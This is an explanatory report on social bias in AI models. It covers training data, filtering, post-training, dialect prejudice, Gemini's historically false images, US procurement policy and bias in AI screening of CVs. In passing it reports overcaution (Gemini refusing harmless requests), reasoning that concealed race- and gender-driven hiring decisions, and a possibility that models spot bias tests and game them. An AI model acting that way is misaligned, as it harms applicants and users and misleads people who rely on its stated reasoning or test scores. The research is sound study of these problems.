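*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that more training data went with fairer results across 194 models of the same general kind, trained on 24 collections with up to 12.8 billion pairs. In its one test involving people, the models had to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities. Models usually do worst on blond men, who are rare in the photographs, because they treat blond hair as a sign that someone is a woman.

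The study scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. This score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the amount of training data and 0.48 with the number of parameters. The second figure is misleading because models with more parameters often differ in other ways too. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did worse 16 times, and on average it scored about half a point lower.

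The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different problems. Hair colour has a correct answer, and a model that has seen more blond men is more likely to get it right. A person's appearance doesn't show whether they are a criminal, so extra pictures can't teach a model to tell. If the new captions link crime to the same groups as the old ones, training on them reinforces the stereotype. Suresh and Guttag's smile detector and job-candidate model differed in the same way.

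A model can therefore improve on one test while getting worse on the other. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. Models trained on larger collections reproduced subtler versions of these judgements, and their overall pattern of judgements was closer to that of humans.

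Sarridis and colleagues also found that carefully filtered collections tended to do better than unfiltered ones. Their most striking result is a 25-point advantage over an unfiltered collection of similar size, which they attribute to curation alone. But the test used pictures of cars, and the makers of the better collection had enriched the data as well as filtering it, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering affects people.

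### Whether bias changes with model size

Recent comparisons of language models show no regular relation between size and social bias. *CoBia* (2025) tested five versions of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found no clear trend. The 32-billion version did best, for no obvious reason. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) tested models that handle both pictures and text, in educational settings. Bias fell steadily with size in one family of models, but in another it peaked at 8 billion parameters and was lower at 32 billion.

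*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) tested models with questions in Spanish and Catalan and found that larger models were generally more biased. Some questions couldn't be answered from the text provided, and when models named a person anyway, their guesses tended to follow stereotypes. But some models also failed when the text did contain the answer. A model that barely understands the questions can look unbiased because its mistakes are random, so part of the apparent rise in bias may be due to larger models reading better.

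Whether bias appears to grow with model size also depends on the format of the test. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) ran the same five benchmarks in two formats, for gender, race and religion. When the tests made models compare groups directly, bias increased significantly with the number of parameters in 9 of 15 cases. When the tests covered each group separately, it did so in only 1 of 15, about what chance would produce. A developer could report that larger models are more biased or that size makes no difference, depending on which format they chose.

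*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger bias in larger models, but it measured bias for or against politicians, countries and companies, which is weak evidence of how a model treats women or Muslims. The study also found that training models to follow instructions reduced bias. Model families differ in this training, which is another reason size alone is a poor guide to bias.

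### Languages and regions since 2013

Data collections now include more languages but have not become much more balanced. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets released between 1990 and 2024. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the group counted more than 600 languages and dataset makers in 67 countries. Both numbers had risen steadily since 2013.

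The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when every country or language has an equal share and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. For the countries where dataset makers are based, it was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant change since 2013. Organisations in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of the material of each type, while those in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text. The only measure of balance that improved was the spread of text across language families, largely because of a few big multilingual projects. Most new datasets still cover a single language.

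The audit counts where a dataset's makers work, which may not be where its contents come from. A German university could publish Swahili recordings, for example. The text part also covers datasets for post-training, not the much larger web crawls used for initial training, but the crawls have a similar imbalance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the multilingual version of C4 covers 101 languages but has little text in many of them, and that this text is much noisier than the English. The English version leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

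### What disappears when websites opt out

Website owners can also change the mixture by refusing to let their pages be copied. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or *crawlers*, may copy its pages. Obeying the file is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it in tests in 2025.

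Blocking grew quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would respect such files. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues found that in mid-2023, about 1% of the text in C4 and two similar collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7% overall, 20% to 33% among the largest sources, and nearly 45% for text from large news sites. They expected collections that respect the blocks to shift away from news and forums, towards company websites and online shops.

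Reliable sites are much more likely to opt out of AI crawling than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared two releases of FineWeb, the parent collection of FineWeb-Edu, and found that the share of text from news outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Blocking may have contributed, but a comparison of two dates can't separate its effect from that of other changes to the web.

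Some websites opt out because of a default setting rather than a decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries. It found that 0.7% of the German sites opted out, compared with 3.8% of the Czech ones, and that defaults chosen by online-shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. When a platform opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of their sites stayed out, compared with at most 2.1% opting out when customers had to switch the setting on themselves. The amount of Czech text available for training could therefore change noticeably if one shop platform changed its default.

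So far, losing these sites seems to have had little effect on what models know. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that had opted out by January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, which cut the text by 8%. The remaining text had slightly less news and science and more personal blogs. A small model trained on it averaged 42.8% on tests of general knowledge, compared with 42.5% for one trained on the full dataset. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, partly because other sites republish news articles. But the tests did not measure how the models described different groups of people.

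Opt-outs may even slightly improve the balance between languages. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, removed text from sites that blocked AI crawlers, and English lost more text than the other languages did. Most of the other losses were in European languages that have plenty of text. Smaller languages would then make up a slightly larger share of a smaller collection.

### When filters remove the people they should protect

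Filtering out abuse is meant to reduce bias, since much online abuse targets minorities, but it can also remove minorities' own writing. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the word list used to clean C4 had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Because a word list ignores context, it can remove a support group's newsletter along with insults that use the same word, and advice on sexual health along with pornography.

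Suppose pages in a minority dialect make up 2% of a crawl, and a filter removes 30% of them but only 5% of all other pages. The dialect's share falls to about 1.5%. If the developer collects ten times as many pages and uses the same filter, the share will still be about 1.5%.

Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on standard hate-speech datasets flagged tweets in African American English as abusive much more often than other tweets. This is label bias in the classifiers' training data. Similar errors can affect a language model that has already been trained. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that detoxifying language models, or adjusting them to produce less toxic text, made them worse at handling minority dialects. If text in a dialect is wrongly scored as toxic, a model that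 learns to avoid toxic text will tend to avoid the dialect too.

*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that the makers of Apertus built a separate toxicity filter for each of nine languages but left text in low-resource languages as it was. This avoids deleting scarce text with an unreliable filter, but speakers of those languages may get a model that has learned from more abusive text.

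### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) questions whether developers should remove toxic text from initial training data. The researchers trained a series of models on data containing different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal representation of it was more distinct from their representations of other things. These models produced more toxic text at first, but they were easier to correct with standard detoxification methods.

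A plausible explanation is that methods for suppressing toxicity work better when a model represents toxicity separately from other concepts, because they can then reduce it without disturbing much else. A model that has rarely seen abuse may not represent it so distinctly. But the results suggest that too much toxic text can again make a model harder to correct, and the researchers have not worked out the best amount.

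The study looked only at toxicity. A stereotype such as the link between men and engineering appears mostly in polite text, and a later correction may not be able to isolate it in the same way. A company that keeps toxic text in its training data and then skips or botches the correction will also release a more toxic model than if it had filtered the text out.

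## Chat and image models: training and instructing them not to stereotype

Filters leave many stereotypes in a language model's training text. After initial training, the model continues a sentence with whatever words its training text makes likely, even if they are insulting. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into a chatbot that avoids such answers.

### How post-training discourages stereotyped answers

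In the most common method, the chatbot writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently reject answers that call a group lazy, the chatbot learns to avoid such answers. Developers can also write principles, such as not endorsing stereotypes, and have a model judge whether answers follow them.

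Both methods mainly affect the kinds of answers that someone thought to compare. A rater will easily spot a problem if a chatbot agrees that women are bad managers. But if it suggests that Ben rather than Julia should run a management workshop, a rater has no reason to object, because the bias is visible only across many such suggestions. A chatbot can therefore learn to reject a stereotype that a user states openly but still rely on the association behind it.

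### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this without mentioning race. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and a standard English translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

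The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. Only the dialect differs between the versions, so if "lazy" is more likely after the dialect version, the model associates the word with the dialect. Results were similar for tweets that were not matched in meaning.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and also asked the models directly about African Americans. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans and with African American English.

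| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (no human feedback) | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 (human feedback) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 (human feedback) | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

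On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), GPT-3.5's adjectives for African Americans averaged 1.05, significantly better than GPT-3's. The adjectives for the dialect averaged −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain. Human feedback seems to have improved the model's descriptions of black people but left its prejudice against the dialect about as strong. But this compares only two models, which may have differed in more than human feedback. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more prejudice against the dialect.

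Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' dialect stereotypes as more negative than any recorded in surveys of people, going back to 1933. But those surveys asked people to choose adjectives for a named group, while the models judged the writers of particular tweets, so people shown the same tweets might have given harsher answers.

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. The models linked dialect speakers with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English speakers with jobs such as professor and economist. In trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers told them that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and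 22.8% for standard English.

Each of eight features of the dialect, such as "ain't" or leaving out "is", triggered the stereotypes on its own. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors in it, and concluded that a general bias against unusual English could not adequately explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice survives because developers know about open racism and train against it, but don't do the same for dialect prejudice. Common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two kinds of English equally. Adding such examples is an obvious remedy, but the study didn't test it. It examined only model size and human feedback. Reward models may even make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which these models often scored text in the dialect lower, which would push a chatbot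 towards standard English.

The newest model in the dialect study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same paired tweets but had models rate the writers on a scale, either one at a time or side by side. The ratings were more biased when models saw both versions. A chatbot might therefore be more biased when an employer asks it to choose between two cover letters than when it scores each one separately.

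### Word associations and decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, also found that comparisons bring out bias. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. When the text did not give enough information to answer a question, the model correctly declined to guess 98% of the time.

The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when the categories match a stereotype and when they don't. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", beside each. The score is

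bias = (share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of "boy" words that fit it) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, five of them in science. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

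Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, all trained with human feedback. Part of the result for "black" and "white" may come from their use as colour words, as in "a black mood". The bias was smaller when the test used African names instead.

In a second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. The models again tended to follow stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. They steered candidates with black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names towards lower-status jobs, but they favoured gay candidates. They refused to answer about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, so post-training had some effect on the decisions.

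GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, but when asked to divide subjects between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may contribute to this, since raters also compare answers in pairs.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose another explanation. They compared the internal workings of models before and after post-training. When a word such as "black" could refer to either race or colour, the post-trained models were less likely to represent it as race in the early stages of processing. This probably kept the models' safeguards against racism from activating, and the word-association bias increased. If this explanation is right, teaching a model to ignore race can make it more biased in this kind of test.

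### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to models from four developers, with and without this reasoning. Most of the models were released in 2025. The test covered 15 of the stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias.

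| Developer and models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the measured bias by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but made no significant difference in the others. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it compares two different models, o3 and GPT-4.1, whereas the Claude result compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. For Llama, the researchers had to prompt the model to reason.

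Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. The word "cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things, such as damage or illness, and models associate it with them. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for words like this. Reasoning may plausibly let a model identify a social stereotype and apply what it learned in post-training. The model might also identify the exercise as a bias test and spread the words evenly, in which case the lower score would be weak evidence of how it treats people elsewhere.

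### Whether such tests predict behaviour

Bai and colleagues found a link between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions. The odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high when the word-association score was 1 as when it was 0, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But they gave the model both tasks in a single prompt, so its answers to the first may have influenced its answers to the second. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, which makes the decisions less like those in real use.

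Psychologists have the same disagreement about people. Apsel and Jones describe growing support for the view that scores on the human test reflect which words and ideas a person has often encountered together rather than a hidden personal attitude. A language model certainly learns which words appear together, and it may associate women's names with weddings without ever turning down a woman for a management job. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype, so they recommend using the word test to find places to investigate.

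The dialect study is somewhat closer to real use, because an employer could ask a model to judge people from their writing. Its murder-case task was unrealistic, because courts don't reach verdicts from tweets, and the researchers measured how likely the models were to produce certain words, not what a chatbot would tell a user who asked for a verdict. Tests in which models screen CVs are more realistic, and some have found bias in the opposite direction.

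### Gemini's historically false images

Image generators had a reputation for showing mostly white people or men when a request didn't specify race or gender. One likely reason is an imbalance in training data. Girrbach and colleagues found about four times as many people labelled white as black in a large image collection.

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, and tried to prevent it from stereotyping. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and complaining that it refused to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

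*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president responsible for search, describes two faults in Gemini. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for "football players" wouldn't always produce people of the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that a request for a white vet or a black teacher should produce exactly that.

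Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Software can vary the people in images by adding words to the user's request before it reaches the image model, so that "a doctor" becomes "a South Asian woman doctor". That works because "a doctor" doesn't determine the person's race or sex. If the software does the same to "a German soldier in 1943", it overrides what the request implies about the soldier's race and sex.

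The older bias is harder to detect than the new one. A picture of a white male doctor isn't wrong in itself, so someone would need to generate perhaps a hundred doctors to see a pattern, whereas one picture of a black Viking was enough to embarrass Google. But a test that only measured how varied the people were would have given Gemini a good score, because it would not have penalised false pictures. A better test would include requests with a historically correct answer, requests that name a group and requests that leave the choice open, and would score each kind separately. Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it, but Raghavan's statement gave no figures for how often either fault had occurred.

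### The US order on ideological neutrality

Gemini's images helped justify a change in US federal policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that limits which language models agencies can buy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order sets two conditions. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

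The order defines a language model as one that responds in natural language, so the basic rule doesn't cover the order's main example, an image generator. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) told agencies to use the same guidance for image tools "where practicable". It gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

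Putting the principles into contracts was difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a clause that drew more than 75 comments. One industry coalition wrote that contractors who use other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

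The version GSA issued at the end of September 2026 mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually, but the government can test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. On 20 October it issued contract templates for enforcing the principles and told purchasing staff that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

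### The case for and against the order

Supporters of the order can point out that Gemini's pictures were false and that Google had changed the results without telling users how. A government that relies on AI for information has good reason to want accurate answers and to know what instructions a model has received. The order also does not apply to the private market, and it lets vendors comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing their choices. A developer could still vary the people in its images if users could see that it was doing so.

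The main objection is that the order's definition of DEI is too broad. It covers not only distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and including concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A cautious vendor might take this to rule out showing more female doctors, or even training a model to treat two dialects equally. Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's order, which stressed protecting people from unlawful discrimination by AI, especially when the government uses it.

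An uncorrected model isn't neutral either. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, the model has to show someone, and the result will depend on which pictures happened to be in its training data. It's clear from the order how a model should depict the Founding Fathers, but not whom it should show as a doctor.

### Whether developers changed their models

No published comparison shows that the order changed how models answer. The closest evidence is a Washington Post test of chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues, reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (August 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of the issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

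Any changes developers made to their models in the year after the order did not make these two neutral by the newspaper's measure. But the test has no results from before July 2025, so it can't show whether the models leaned further left or less far left before then. It also measured only political opinions, and a chatbot could give both sides of every policy debate and still rate a dialect speaker as less intelligent. To find out what the order did, researchers would need to give the same political questions, dialect tests and word-association tests to versions of a model from before and after it.

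## Language models that screen job applicants: prompts, blinding and internal edits

An employer can screen CVs with a language model without training one itself, whereas pymetrics had to train its models. It can give a general-purpose model the CV, a job description and an instruction to say whether the applicant deserves an interview. In a survey of nearly 500 recruiters, 21% said they used AI specifically to screen CVs, according to Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026). If the model is biased, the employer can add an instruction, hide some details from the model, or edit the model's internals if it has access to them.

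### The paired-CV experiment

Researchers usually test for this bias by giving a model the same CV under different names, such as a man's and a woman's. Since only the name changes, any consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the name. Economists have long tested human employers the same way, as in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters.

A bias test is more informative if it includes a version of the application with no name or pronoun. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that some models marked candidates down merely for showing demographic signals. If a model penalised men and women equally for this, comparing their scores would show no bias.

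The experiment can't predict how many people from each group an employer will select. A model could ignore names and still recommend fewer women because it marks down applicants with career breaks.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

In an experiment reported by the University of Washington (2024), three models ranked CVs for more than 500 real job listings. The researchers varied the names on the CVs, using 120 first names typical of black and white men and women. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, men's names did better in 14 of 27 tests and women's in three. White-associated names did better than black-associated ones in 85.1% of tests, according to the same article.

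Most studies of chatbots that screen job applicants have found that they favour women over men. *Auditing large language models*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which the models favoured women but disadvantaged black men. *JobFair* (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

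The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. The Washington study used retrieval models, which turn each CV and job listing into a list of numbers and rank CVs by how closely their numbers match the listing's. Chatbots also go through post-training, which Gaebler and colleagues suspect caused the tilt towards women and non-white candidates, though they say the cause is unclear.

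*Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) points to occupation as another factor. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations and then scored them. That is 60 CVs for each model and occupation. The study's registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, has three conditions: the applicant is identified to the model as a woman, identified as a man, or not identified by gender.

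Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. The average gap across all the occupations was close to zero, so an overall audit would have missed the bias, as with pymetrics.

Small differences in score can matter near a cut-off. In a simulated first round of selection for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. The women's impact ratio would pass the 0.8 test at 0.90 if half the men got through, but would fail it at 0.76 if only 20% of the men did.

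Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these offsetting gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. But they can't explain the results of Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), in which 22 models chose between a man's CV and a woman's and favored the women in every occupation, including male-dominated ones.

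The designs also differ. The models Rozado tested compared two candidates side by side, a format that has increased bias in other tests, and the order of the CVs affected their choices. In the PNAS study, the models had written the CVs differently for men and women. Women's CVs more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Even without names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program could tell 81% of the time whether a model had written a CV for a man or a woman.

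The scores changed even when the researchers swapped only the stated gender on the same document. Women could be disadvantaged both when a model wrote their CV and when a model scored it. Giving the models more detail about a candidate's education and experience reduced the differences in wording but not the bias in scoring.

Results also depend on how a test signals gender. When the prompt stated gender, the models suggested 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When only a name signalled gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more.

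### Instructions that fail in realistic settings

The easiest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They tested the instructions on 111 real CVs from information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender.

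When the prompt contained little besides the CV, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CVs, despite the instructions. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

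Meta's description of its culture mentions wanting people from all backgrounds, but removing every such phrase made little difference to the bias. Having the models reason before answering eliminated the bias, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

A recruiter who read the models' reasoning would not have noticed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

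Asking the models for gender neutrality also changed almost nothing in the PNAS study. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Carrasco Farré said that many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

### Instructions that move answers further from blind ones

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) judged instructions by the gap between groups and by whether a model's answers matched those it gave when it didn't know a person's race or gender. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that left out race and used "they".

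They measured each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 can raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%. The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones on average.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
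| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although most narrowed the average gaps between groups. Suppose a model's log-odds of saying yes are 2 when it doesn't know an applicant's race, 3 when it knows the applicant is black, and 2 when it knows the applicant is white. If an instruction raises the last two to 6, the gap disappears, but the model is now much more inclined to say yes to either applicant than when it doesn't know their race.

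The first three instructions also left some bias between groups. Both models still favoured black people, and Qwen still favoured women. In a few scenarios the bias reversed. GPT-4.1 had favoured men for a scholarship, but when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by more than it had favoured men. Qwen had slightly favoured women for the same scholarship, but it favoured men after being told not to discriminate.

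### Asking a copy that has not seen the trait

The last row of the table suggests that a model, like a person, can't reliably ignore what it has read. But a model can consult a fresh copy of itself that never saw the information, and Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy. The model reads the application, writes a version without race or gender, sends it to the copy and receives an answer. It then makes the final decision.

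The models seldom used the tool unless the prompt gave them a reason to. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted their copies. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these messages, but when told to ignore race and gender, it left in a gendered pronoun a third of the time. Qwen did so more than three quarters of the time.

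The researchers therefore tested the final step separately, by giving each model its copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models nearly always followed that answer. Their own answers no longer significantly favoured any group, and were closer to the blind answers than they had been under any of the instructions.

If the employer's software can remove names and pronouns before the model processes a CV, the model doesn't need to consult a copy of itself. Consulting a copy is more useful when that information has already come up in a conversation. It takes extra computing but leaves a record of the copy's input and whether the model overruled the copy's answer. In a separate test on personal disputes, both models were generally more likely to overrule the copy when its answer had gone against the user.

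Blinding works less well when the rest of a CV reveals the trait. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An employer could delete the college too, but would lose information about the candidate's education. The 81% accuracy in the PNAS study suggests that ordinary wording can also reveal gender, at least when a model that knew the applicant's gender wrote the CV.

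### How to remove a direction from a model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the model represents race and gender internally. Each layer of a language model turns every word it reads into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Activations differ slightly, on average, between texts about black candidates and texts about white candidates, and the researchers can remove the direction of that difference.

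An invented example with only two numbers per activation shows the steps:

1. Run texts about both groups through the model and average the activations. Say the averages are (5, 5) for white candidates and (2, 1) for black candidates.
2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4). Divide by its length, 5, to get the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8).
3. Find how far each average lies along *u* by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for white candidates and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for black candidates. The midpoint is 4.5.
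4. When the model reads a new CV, shift each activation along *u* until its position is 4.5.

In symbols, an activation *v* becomes

*v* − (*v*·*u* − 4.5)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the position from step 3. Suppose a CV with a white-sounding name produces (7, 6), and the same CV with a black-sounding name produces (4, 2). Their positions are 9 and 4, and the edit turns both into (4.3, 2.4). Later layers then have nothing from which to tell the two candidates apart.

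A simpler edit shifts every activation to position 0 instead of the midpoint. This would also make the two CVs identical, at (1.6, −1.2), but would move them much further from the model's usual values. In early trials, it left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers used the midpoint. They also scaled the direction so that numbers that vary a lot anyway counted for less.

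They applied the edit for both race and gender to every word at every layer of four open models. In the realistic settings where instructions had failed, gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 percentage point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5 points. They derived the directions from short artificial texts that indicated race and gender through names and other explicit signals, but the edit also reduced bias based on applicants' colleges.

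The edit had little effect on general ability in two of the models. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5. The larger Gemma-3 model lost 1.1 and the smaller one 3.7. In settings where the models hadn't been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

### Less internal bias, more varied recommendations

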